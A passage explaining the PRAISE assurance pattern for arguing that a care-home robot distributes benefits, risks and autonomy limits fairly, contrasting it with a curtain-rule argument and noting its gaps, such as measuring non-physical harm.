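The three arguments below the justice argument produce three tables, which list who gains, who bears the remaining risks and whose autonomy the system restricts. The developers then look for unfair combinations, such as a group that bears risk without any benefit or a distribution that entrenches existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and affected people, or their representatives, discuss the overall distribution. They move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until everyone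 can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise.

This would catch problems that the four claims miss. A camera that can tell whether residents are dressed also films night staff and visitors, who may get nothing in return. The robot could apply the curtain rule perfectly and still treat them unfairly. Under PRAISE, the care home would have to change the design or compensate the staff and visitors, and if neither worked, it should not use the robot.

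People's views also play different roles in the two arguments. In the curtain argument, acceptance is a fact that a trial can measure. In PRAISE, the question is whether an objection would be reasonable, so one resident's complaint can outweigh general satisfaction, and a powerful group's complaint may count for little. Porter and colleagues recommend that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion from serving whoever has the most influence. Trial results would be useful evidence in that discussion, particularly about people who find it hard to speak up in meetings.

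PRAISE does not explain how to carry out the analysis at each stage. An engineer showing that the robot does no unjustified harm would still need something like the claims about the rule, the decision module and perception, with a suitable test for each. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure non-physical harm or limits on autonomy. Their only example is an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre, and they want to try the pattern on real systems next. One robot in one care home would be a manageable place to start, because the researchers could talk to nearly everyone it affects.
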